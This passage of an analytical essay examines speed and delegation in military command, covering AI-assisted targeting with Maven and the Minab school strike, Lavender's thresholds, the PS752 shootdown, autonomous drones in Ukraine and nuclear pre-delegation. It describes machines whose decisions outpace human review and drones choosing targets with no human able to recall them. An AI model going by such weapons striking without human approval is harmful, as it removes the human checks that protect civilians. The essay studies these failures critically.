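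There is less evidence on accuracy than on speed. Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Pentagon data reported by Military Times. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total at 13,000 by the end of the first month. Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status.

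### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Most of the public evidence about the cause comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports their account.

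The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 a wall separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Planners entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and Maven recommended it for the first day.

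NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018. The officials' image may have been less detailed, or older than the report suggests.

The record passed up the chain much as the Chinese ship report did, except that the missing information was the age of the finding. The label "Revolutionary Guard facility" had once been correct, and it looked the same after it became false. According to Bloomberg, as quoted in *Провал розвідки і технологій* from the Ukrainian outlet Focus.ua, one official involved in the inquiry said they had been confident in their intelligence and that Minab had taught them never to be too confident.

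Three faults could have contributed to the strike, and public debate often treats them as one. The database contained stale data because the site's record had not been updated after the site changed. An AI error would mean that the software produced a wrong result from its inputs, for example by classifying a school in an image as a barracks. Automation bias would mean that people relied on Maven to detect a problem that it missed.

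The evidence that the data was stale is strong, since several news organisations reported it from different sources and satellite images confirm that the site had changed. A planner using a paper list with the same outdated entry could have made the same mistake. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the records that Maven used.

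There is no public evidence of an AI error in the Minab school strike. Maven's 60% rate of identifying objects explains little, because the site already had a label before the software processed it. If Maven ranked it highly, that was a reasonable result for a site wrongly labelled a naval headquarters. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) concludes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

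Automation bias probably played some part. Officials in the inquiry said that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If those staff checked less as a result, they made an error of omission, as Skitka's students did. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The military and Palantir each have an interest in reducing their own share of the blame, but both accounts could be true, because the software may have worked as designed while its users believed it did more.

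But staff may also have skipped checks because they had no time or no people to do them. The administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to settle targets. Work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes with Maven. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from those teams reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was customary but not required, and it is unclear whether it would have exposed the mistake.

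United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon's report could settle some of these questions, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (2026) reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold it until at least after the midterms. For now, Minab is poor evidence that slow approval makes a hierarchy fail, because the target went through the normal stages of review and the missiles flew on schedule. If anything, the pressure to approve targets quickly weakened the checks that might have removed the school from the list.

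### What changed afterwards

After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Central Command also changed how it uses the software in dozens of ways, according to *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, an article in the Russian outlet 72news.ru that relays Bloomberg's reporting. The command added public data sources on where civilians are, and AI now checks more information about what a building is used for. Some defence officials and experts privately warned that the chance of a similar strike was still high.

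Using public data may be the most useful of these changes. The school had a website and was active on social media, so a simple search might have exposed the false label. A check against the military database alone could miss an outdated record that is consistent with the other records.

The new functions also give staff more reason to expect Maven to flag bad intelligence, so they may check even less themselves. The outcome could still be safer overall, as in the earlier example of a machine that improves while its operator relaxes. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing how many stale records the software misses, and one anonymous account of "some anomalies" doesn't provide that number.

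### Lavender and the choice of threshold

Lavender, an Israeli military decision-support system that helped to identify suspected militants in Gaza, has caused a similar dispute. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that early in the Gaza war, soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's recommendations. According to Keating's summary of the account, they did so despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10% of the time. Early reports also claimed that operators had only seconds to decide on each strike.

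Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators spent only seconds on each name was probably incorrect. Citing a 2024 report by Dwoskin, they argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. This reply is a cautiously worded footnote, so it does not refute the whole +972 account. Even if operators took several minutes over each name, they could still approve nearly all of them.

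The reply does draw attention to an earlier decision. Software of this kind can score how likely each person is to be a militant, and someone has to choose the score above which a name goes on the list. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict threshold produces 1,000 names, 2% of them wrong, and a loose one produces 5,000 names, 10% of them wrong. The strict list contains 20 errors and the loose one 500. If careful reviewers caught half of the errors on the loose list, 250 would remain, more than twelve times as many as on the strict list with no review.

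In this example, the commander who sets the threshold affects the result far more than the operators who approve each name. If those operators must accept anyone above the threshold, giving them more time changes nothing. If they may use their own judgement, both accounts can be right, because a loose threshold puts many innocent people on the list and operators who review it hastily fail to take them off.

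### Review time per target

When software produces more targets, the same staff have less time to review each one. The average time per target is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each works, divided by the number of targets.

News reports on the Iran war describe a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) describes around 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or one every 48 seconds. These averages don't show how long each review took, because planners had chosen many of the targets before the war began, and many people were working at once.

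The same article describes an aim of making 1,000 friend-or-foe decisions in an hour. The table combines that aim with the two staff sizes from the Maven comparison, and assumes that everyone on the team spends all their time reviewing.

| Reviewers | Staff time per target at 100 an hour | Staff time per target at 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 200 | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
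| 2,000 | 20 hours | 2 hours |

Seventy-two seconds may be enough to confirm a tank in open desert if the software has already gathered the evidence on one screen, but it is not enough to find out whether a building's use has changed since the last inspection. If two people must review every target and the team stays the same size, each person gets only 36 seconds per target.

The cuts at Central Command show the same effect. If checking one site for civilians takes half an hour, checking 1,000 takes 500 hours. Ten people could finish in 50 hours each, but one person would need more than 12 working weeks.

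Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A commander who wants both volume and review can hire more reviewers, approve fewer targets, or concentrate the review on the riskiest ones. If 20 people reviewed only the 50 most doubtful of 1,000 targets each hour, they would have 24 minutes for each. But someone has to pick out those 50, and a filter that relied on the military database would not have selected the school in Minab for review, because the database listed it as a military site.

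## Delegated authority, lost communications and unauthorised fire

A commander who can't review every target in time can let a subordinate decide. As the worked example showed, one level of command answers in time far more often than three levels do. Delegation saves time without new software or extra staff. But the commander has to set the conditions for firing in advance, and the subordinate has to apply them to events the commander may not have foreseen.

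### How delegation goes wrong

A headquarters that expects an air attack overnight might allow a missile battery to fire at "fast, low aircraft from the west" without asking first. Two crews could easily disagree about what counts as fast or low. Vague permission can also become broader as people pass it on, as it did with the Andrews fighters on 11 September 2001.

Even a precise order can go out of date. If a civil airport west of the battery opens at six in the morning, the overnight order then covers airliners. Headquarters can withdraw it, but only if someone there notices the problem and can still reach the battery. If the link has failed, the crew keeps acting on a permission that its commander would like to cancel.

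A crew that must ask permission to fire can misread silence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew reports an aircraft it thinks is equally likely to be civilian or hostile. Headquarters would hurry to protect a civilian aircraft, so it would stay silent for 20 seconds in only 10% of civilian cases, compared with 50% of hostile ones. If the link is working, 20 seconds of silence therefore raises the chance that the aircraft is hostile from 50% to 83%. If the link is dead, the crew hears nothing in either case, so the chance stays at 50%, but a crew that doesn't know the link is dead would still put it at 83%.

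### The alert around Tehran

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Two governments published the main accounts. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) draws on Iranian records and witnesses. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) relies on public sources and classified intelligence, because its forensic team had no access to the evidence in Iran.

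At about two that morning, Iran had fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the American strike that killed General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected a counterattack, put its air defences on the highest alert and moved mobile launchers to temporary positions around the capital. One of the launchers was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force, later said that the air defence network had warned its units of incoming cruise missiles several times that night, and that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire".

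Tehran's main airport stayed open, and nine airliners left it before PS752. Iran's military had judged that the risk of mistaking a departing airliner for a threat was low. Its only precaution that applied to PS752 was to require air defence officers, from about four o'clock, to approve each departure before the pilots could start their engines, so that the defence network would know which aircraft were civilian. PS752 received this approval about 20 minutes before the missile crew detected it. Neither government has produced evidence that anyone told the missile crew about the flight.

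### Forty-three seconds

The launcher's direction system was misaligned with true north by 107 degrees according to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran, or 105 degrees according to Iran's final report of March 2021. PS752 was southeast of the launcher, at a bearing of 143 degrees, and flying northwest. The 107-degree error put it at 250 degrees on the operator's screen, west-southwest of the launcher and flying northeast. An airliner leaving Tehran therefore appeared to be approaching the city from the direction of Iraq.

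The times below come from Iran's final report, as the Government of Canada quotes it. The earlier Iranian report gives slightly different times and allows for an error of three seconds.

| Tehran time | Event | Seconds after detection |
|---|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects PS752 | 0 |
| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report it to the coordination centre | 23 |
| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile | 43 |
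| 06:14:56 | The cockpit recorder picks up a sound like an explosion | 60 |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires the second missile | 73 |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft crashes | 267 |

The operator's message never appeared in the coordination centre's recordings. Under the Iranian procedure, an operator who couldn't reach the centre and had no order to fire was not allowed to fire. He waited 20 seconds without a reply, decided that the target was a threat and launched.

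If this account is right, a person fired without authorisation. According to the Iranian report, the operator analysed the information, classified the target and fired both missiles. The evidence points to human action under a rigid rule. Janes (2020) wrote that the Tor-M1 "independently and incorrectly" assessed the aircraft as a threat and fired, which could suggest that the machine acted alone, but nothing in either government's account supports that reading.

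The operator may have had more time than he thought. Hajizadeh said that the operator had ten seconds to decide, but the timeline shows 20 seconds after the attempted call alone. The launcher could still engage the same aircraft 30 seconds after the first shot, so with hindsight the operator could have waited at least that long, although he would have given up the chance of a second shot at what he believed was a cruise missile. Missile experts also told the Canadian team that he could probably have stopped a missile in flight by cutting off its radar guidance, which gave him roughly another 17 seconds after the first launch.

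The false direction doesn't fully explain his mistake. According to the same experts, the misalignment should not have affected how the aircraft's speed or climb appeared to him. It is unclear how precisely his display showed height, or what else he could check. The Russian equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may use a different radio band from civilian transponders, in which case no airliner would have responded to a query. The Tor-M1 usually has a camera that might have picked up PS752's flashing lights in the dark, but Iran has not said whether this launcher had a working one or whether the operator used it.

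### What is still in dispute

Iran and Canada disagree most about the officers above the operator. Iran's final report states that moving the launcher 100 metres at 04:54 introduced the misalignment. It also states that the launcher then stood by until 06:07, five minutes before PS752 took off. If the radar was off while the launcher stood by, PS752 was the first departure the crew could see from the new position, so nobody had much chance to notice the misalignment.

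The Government of Canada's team found this hard to believe. A launcher that moves such a short distance under its own power doesn't normally need realigning, and an hour on standby makes little sense during the highest state of alert. The team thinks the launcher was probably operating the whole time. In that case, four other airliners that took off between 05:00 and 05:39 would also have appeared in the wrong part of the sky, and the next level of command should have noticed.

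The Canadian team assumes that the operator reported those four flights as the procedure required. If he did, and the officers above him withheld permission each time, the rule protected four airliners from the faulty launcher, but not the fifth. If he didn't report them, his superiors had fewer chances to find the fault than the team supposes. The launcher's recordings might settle the question, but Iran has not shared them.

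The account of the failed call is just as uncertain. Hajizadeh suggested that the cause was jamming or an overloaded network. Tehran's military prosecutor said that nobody had found solid evidence of a cyberattack or interference with the defence network. The Canadian team also found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely, either because the network couldn't carry all the messages or because the officers receiving them couldn't keep up. The team could not confirm that the operator had tried to call.

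The operator's message might have saved the aircraft if it had got through. Janes notes that the coordination centre might have realised that the launcher was misaligned, since it had cleared PS752 for take-off four minutes earlier. Janes's timing is slightly off, because air defence had approved the engine start about 20 minutes earlier and the airport's control tower then gave the take-off clearance. Iran has also not explained where the centre that should have received the message sat in the chain of command. Still, an officer with a correct radar picture would have seen an airliner to the southeast and probably nothing where the operator reported a threat.

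Iran and Canada both have interests in the case. Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, then put most of the blame on one operator and excluded the military's wider role from its safety investigation. Canada lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations. PS752 Justice (2023), an investigation by the association of the victims' families, also accuses Iran's investigators of breaching international rules. But the two governments are close on the central question of approval. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without it. The team thought Iran had probably delegated authority to fire further down the chain of command than usual that night, but was very unlikely to have delegated it to the operator.

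PS752 therefore comes closer than any of the earlier cases to the second failure in the claim, in which someone bypasses a hierarchy that hasn't answered in time. It is weaker evidence that long chains of command cause such failures, because the operator needed an answer from only one level up, and that level may never have received the question. A better radio link could well have saved the aircraft. Permitting the operator to decide for himself would have made the shot authorised but would not have prevented it.

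### Perrow's dilemma

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the people who run some systems face contradictory demands. He sorted systems by two properties. In a *tightly coupled* system, each step quickly triggers the next with little slack, so people can't pause to think. In a system with *complex interactions*, separate faults can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators can't see at the time.

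In a tightly coupled system, people have to respond at once, without debate, so a central authority must decide the responses beforehand and make sure everybody follows them. If the system is also complex, operators need local discretion, because those closest to a strange combination of faults have the best chance of working out what is going on. Operators of such a system must therefore obey instantly and also think for themselves.

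| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Either structure can work (most factories) | Central control (dams) |
| Complex interactions | Local discretion (universities) | Both at once (nuclear power stations, military early warning) |

Perrow concluded that no structure suits the systems in the bottom right corner, and that they will occasionally have serious accidents even if everyone is competent and careful. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, however rare they are.

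Air defence around Tehran fits this description fairly well. The crew had seconds to act, which favours a fixed rule, but it faced a combination of faults that the people who wrote the rule had probably not imagined. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran describes four links in the chain of events: the misalignment, the failed message, the wrong identification and the launch without permission. It argues that the crew would not have fired on the aircraft if any one of these had not occurred.

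If four safeguards each fail independently one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. But the alert that night could have weakened all of them, because it put the launcher in a new position, filled the network with messages and led the operator to expect cruise missiles. If a high alert raises each safeguard's chance of failing to one in two, all four fail together one time in 16. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a procedure that seems safe on an ordinary day may offer little protection during the kind of alert it was written for.

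Perrow's theory is hard to test, because nobody has a reliable way to measure complexity or coupling. Almost any accident looks complex once investigators have listed everything that went wrong. His dilemma is also less strict than it seems, since an organisation can centralise some decisions and leave others to the people on the spot. American air defence doctrine does this by setting the level of approval for each type of target.

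### Aircraft carriers and Sagan's reply

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, gave a more hopeful answer. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they described flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, where jets take off and land about a minute apart on a crowded deck. Carriers seem to have both of Perrow's dangerous properties, and their crews are young and change constantly. But carriers have few serious accidents for the number of flights they handle.

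The researchers' explanation was that authority on a carrier shifts with the pace of work. In quiet periods the ship follows its steep formal hierarchy. When the pace rises, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Several people follow each landing over different channels and can correct one another. Even the most junior sailor on deck can stop flight operations without asking permission, and the Navy doesn't punish a sailor who does so in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

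This suggests that a hierarchy can shift between central control and local discretion. But the junior sailor on a carrier deck has the authority to stop a landing, which is usually safe because the pilot can normally go round and try again, whereas the operator near Tehran decided on his own to fire. Letting every member of a launcher's crew halt an engagement would be much closer to the carrier's practice than letting each of them start one. The Tor-M1 generally has a crew of three or four, and Iran has never explained what the rest of the crew were doing.

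Carrier crews also practise the same operations day after day and get quick, obvious feedback. A launcher crew may spend a whole career without facing a real cruise missile, and the crew near Tehran had been in its position for only a few hours. The Government of Canada's team had information that the operator may have trained others on the Tor-M1. If that is true, expertise in working the equipment was not enough. The crew needed to know which aircraft were in the sky, and the coordination centre had that knowledge. Moving authority to the people with the relevant expertise would therefore have meant moving it up to the centre.

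The American political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He concluded that the record supported Perrow more than the researchers who had studied carriers. Extra safeguards can make a system more complicated and hide its faults. Strict discipline and strong loyalty, which help a crew to act together without detailed orders, can also lead it to cover up mistakes. Organisations learn less from near misses than they should, because the people who know about them expect to be blamed.

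Sagan's last point fits what happened after PS752. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran similarly opens its report by warning that a search for the guilty encourages others to hide their errors and leaves the causes in place for the next crew. It states in a footnote that military measures have reduced the chance of a repeat to "an improbable level", but does not describe any of them. The Canadian team complained the following year that Iran had still not shown what had changed. This is only one case, and a government facing lawsuits has reasons for secrecy that have little to do with how organisations learn.

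La Porte later objected that his group had never claimed that such organisations could avoid accidents for ever, only that some do far better than theory predicts. The reply is reasonable and narrows the disagreement. Sagan doesn't deny that good practice lowers the accident rate, but he doubts that it can lower the rate far enough when a single accident would be catastrophic.

### Mission command and command by negation

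Mission command, which grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian practice, is one of two well-known ways armed forces give subordinates more freedom. The superior sets only the aim. Suppose a colonel tells a captain to keep the enemy from crossing a river before dawn. If the captain finds that the bridge has already collapsed, she can move her troops to a nearby ford without asking, because she knows the purpose of the order.

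Under command by negation, which the US Navy uses in its carrier groups, subordinates report what they intend to do and do it unless their superior forbids it. The officer in charge of a group's air defence can therefore act against an incoming aircraft at once. The group's commander listens and steps in only to cancel the action, and can still catch a mistake if there is time to speak.

Mission command works better when a link fails because it needs less communication. It depends on the subordinate's judgement and on the commander and subordinate understanding each other, which takes long training and usually some shared experience. Command by negation demands less of the subordinate but relies more on radio contact. It treats silence as consent, so any action the subordinate intends counts as approved when the link fails.

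Neither mission command nor command by negation would have saved PS752, because both address slow approval by a superior, and the problem near Tehran was that a subordinate mistook an airliner for a cruise missile. Under mission command, an operator told to protect Tehran from cruise missiles would have fired at what he took to be one. Under command by negation, he would have announced the shot, heard no objection and fired. In either case, the same 176 people would have died, and the shot would have counted as an authorised mistake.

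Requiring a receipt is one way to make command by negation safer. The subordinate may treat silence as consent only if the superior's equipment has confirmed that the message arrived, and must otherwise hold fire. Confirmation could take a second or two. This rule would have kept the operator near Tehran from firing if he had obeyed it, but he was already required to hold fire. It also gives an enemy a reason to jam the link, since jamming would then stop the battery from firing. American doctrine avoids that weakness by letting a cut-off battery fight on under its last orders, but this increases the risk of mistakes.

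The same choice is harder with nuclear weapons, where pre-delegation keeps retaliation possible after an attack on the leadership but lets more people decide to use them.

### When the subordinate is a machine

Mission command loses much of its value when the subordinate is a machine. Suppose a commander wants to stop fuel from reaching enemy tanks, and engineers train a drone to recognise and attack fuel storage tanks. A human officer who finds the depot abandoned and refugees camping there can see that the attack no longer serves its purpose. The drone would still attack, because its designers turned the aim into a description of a target, and it cannot act on any part of the aim they left out.

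Newer software can take instructions in ordinary language, which might narrow this gap. But a commander would still need evidence of how the software interprets an order in circumstances nobody mentioned. With a human subordinate, that evidence comes from working together for months or years.

Command by negation is easier to apply to a machine. Patriot and Aegis already work this way in automatic mode. The weakness is that a machine can make decisions faster than a supervisor can review them. If it announces 20 intended shots in a minute and the supervisor needs five seconds to consider each one, he or she can consider only 12, and the other eight go ahead with consent that is only formal.

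Machines can follow a rigid rule more reliably than a frightened person can. An electronic lock that blocked every launch without a code from the coordination centre would have stopped the shot at PS752, whatever the operator believed. It would also have prevented the crew from firing at a real cruise missile if the link had failed. Whoever installs such a lock chooses in advance which of these two disasters to risk, and the crew can't change that choice when a target appears.

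### Drones that lose their link

Small attack drones have made lost communications an everyday problem. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals that connect drones to their pilots and the satellite signals that drones use to navigate, and a drone can lose one without losing the other. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones that respond to the loss of satellite navigation by recognising landmarks such as crossroads, and then either return home or fly on until the signal comes back. The ability to navigate this way doesn't necessarily include the authority to select targets.

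The usual way to deal with jamming of the link between pilot and drone is to let the drone finish an attack that a person has begun. The pilot locks on to a truck in the video feed, and the drone's software steers the last stretch alone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently this was the only large-scale use of machine vision in either side's drones. If jamming cuts the link after the pilot has locked on, the attack is still authorised, because a person with the authority to choose the target did so. However, the pilot can no longer call off the attack if, for example, a bus pulls up beside the truck.

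Ukraine's Hornet drone can recognise a Russian truck or armoured vehicle and select it as a target without a connection to its pilot, according to an analyst quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a repost of a FRANCE 24 article. FRANCE 24 analysed videos of 13 Hornet strikes, nine of which took place more than 80 kilometres behind the front line. At an assumed speed of 40 metres per second, a drone takes 33 minutes to fly 80 kilometres. If the drone loses contact soon after launch, the last human judgement about the area may be half an hour old when it strikes.

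Such an attack is still authorised if the drone's commanders have decided that it may choose its own target after losing contact. They have delegated engagement authority to the drone under a stated condition, as they might to a battery that has been cut off. The attack is unauthorised if the commanders ordered that the drone return home on losing contact, but the pilots switched on target selection anyway. It is a technical accident if the pilots set the drone to return but a software fault made it attack. A bystander could not tell these three attacks apart, and an investigator would need the orders, the drone's settings and the record of its communications link to do so.

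### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officers and drone experts concluded that no person had chosen its final target. According to Meduza's account of their findings, operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software searched for objects it had been trained to recognise, probably propane tanks.

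The drone was one of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found no antennas for communicating with an operator, but they found cameras and small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars each. The missing antennas alone are weak evidence of autonomous targeting. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone could also fly a fixed route to fixed coordinates. The code on an unencrypted computer is better evidence, because experts said it revealed the kinds of objects the system was trained to attack.

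All of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The New York Times reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones that had failed to explode, but their article doesn't mention the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the newspaper that, if confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) calls them the first deaths that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Neither claim implies that these were the first people ever killed by an autonomous weapon.

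The drone also seems to have missed its target. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded early. If so, poor steering was the immediate cause of the three deaths, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same building. But the operators had still sent a weapon that nobody could recall to a petrol station used by civilians.

On the available evidence, the drones' autonomy was authorised. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and these arrived in organised waves, so a rogue crew is an unlikely explanation. Slow approval was not a factor, and the drones did not operate beyond the autonomy their operators had allowed. That doesn't make the attack lawful, because a commander can authorise an unlawful attack.

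The person at the launcher near Tehran could at least try to ask for approval, but fired without it. The drone over Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so nobody could approve a strike once it was in the air. Any human check on such a drone has to come before launch, when someone decides which objects the software should look for and where to send the drone. Ukraine's forces face the same decisions. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that they are testing drones that choose their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, although Meduza found no reports of deaths from those attacks.

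## Nuclear warning and retaliation: minutes to decide

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch. A government that believes missiles are on their way can wait for them to land and retaliate with whatever survives, or it can fire its own missiles before the warheads arrive, which strategists call *launch under attack*. Launching early lets it use silo-based missiles that the attack might otherwise destroy, but it must act on what its sensors and computers report before any warhead has exploded.

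*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary, says that launch under attack became part of US war planning in the late 1970s. It cites the analyst Bruce Blair, who thought the change weakened older safeguards, such as waiting for confirmation that an attack was real.

### From detection to an order

A Senate inquiry by Hart and Goldwater (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describes how the American system worked at the time. Satellites detected a launch first, from the heat of the rocket engine, and radars picked up the missile itself several minutes later. Because the two kinds of sensor relied on different physical effects, whatever deceived one was unlikely to deceive the other. Officers at four command posts then compared what they saw: NORAD in Colorado; Strategic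 Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and a reserve centre in Maryland.

The officers begin with a *missile display conference*. They held 147 of these conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or about two a week. If NORAD's commander thinks a threat may be real, a *threat assessment conference* brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Four took place in the same period. The last step, a *missile attack conference*, brings in the president, and nobody had called one by October 1980.

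| Step | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Flight of a land-based missile from the Soviet Union | About 30 minutes |
| Warning from satellites | 25 to 30 minutes |
| Warning from the northern radars alone | About 15 minutes |
| Warning of a launch from a submarine near the coast (1960s equipment) | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Official assessment of the false alarm of 9 November 1979 | Under 6 minutes |
| President's time to order retaliation | 3 to 7 minutes |

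The last figure comes from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, as reported in a colleague's memoirs. It is much lower than the 18 minutes in the earlier example, presumably because staff must first confirm the warning, find the president and get advisers on the line. According to an analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), the president would then hear whether nuclear weapons could achieve the objective and what the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications were. Five minutes is too short to weigh all of that properly.

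A missile from a submarine leaves even less time. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon told Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, that a radar had detected one off the coast of Oregon. The object was really part of a rocket falling out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom said the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

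A president in Washington might need the warning time to escape. In 1978 the Defense Science Board found that a president there could either command the forces until the attack arrived or try to get away, "but not both". The blog *our greatest blessings come to us by way of madness* (2012) quotes the finding in a repost of National Security Archive material.

### Always and never

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described the central difficulty of controlling nuclear weapons as the "always/never" problem. The weapons must always fire when the proper authority orders it, or an enemy might believe it could attack safely, but must never fire otherwise, whether through an accident, a theft or an unauthorised decision. Most measures that help with one aim make the other harder to achieve.

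Central control and locks mainly serve "never". During the Berlin crisis of the early 1960s, American units in Europe had orders not to fire nuclear weapons without specific authority from the US commander there, according to documents reposted in OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*. But a crew can break an order, as the missile operator near Tehran broke a similar rule. A *permissive action link* is stronger because it is a coded lock that stops the crew from arming the weapon until someone higher up supplies the code. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists government papers from June 1962 on such locks for NATO's weapons, and from August 1963 on locks for long-range Minuteman missiles.

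Such a lock, like the one imagined for the launcher near Tehran, also stops a loyal crew from firing if everyone who knows the code is dead. Pre-delegation avoids this problem but relies on more people to judge correctly when to fire.

### Authority given in advance

For years, without telling the public, American presidents gave military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) traces the decisions. In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In late 1959 he approved instructions allowing the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air commands to use nuclear weapons when urgency did not permit "a specific decision by the President", or by whoever was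 empowered to act for him.

Eisenhower tried to limit commanders' advance authority to use nuclear weapons. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how he tightened the drafts so that nobody would assume the authority through accident or misinformation. He thought that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or a successor. But the instructions did not clearly separate nuclear attacks on American forces overseas from conventional ones. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

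An invented example shows why a president might authorise a handful of commanders to retaliate. Suppose each has a 50% chance of surviving a surprise attack with working communications, and a one-in-1,000 chance in any crisis of wrongly deciding that the conditions for firing have been met. With one commander, the chance that somebody can retaliate is 50%, and the chance of a wrongful launch is 0.1%. With seven, those chances are 99.2% and 0.7%. Doubling the number to 14 raises the chance that somebody can retaliate by less than one percentage point but doubles the chance of a wrongful launch. The calculation assumes that the commanders' fates and errors are independent, so a single false report that reached all seven would make the arrangement much more dangerous.

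McGeorge Bundy, an aide to President John F. Kennedy, warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action could start a nuclear war "on his own initiative if he could not reach you". Kennedy left in place the instructions that allowed this, and they were still in force during the Cuban missile crisis. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried in 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, but a year later he recommended that President Lyndon Johnson approve updated instructions that were "basically the same".

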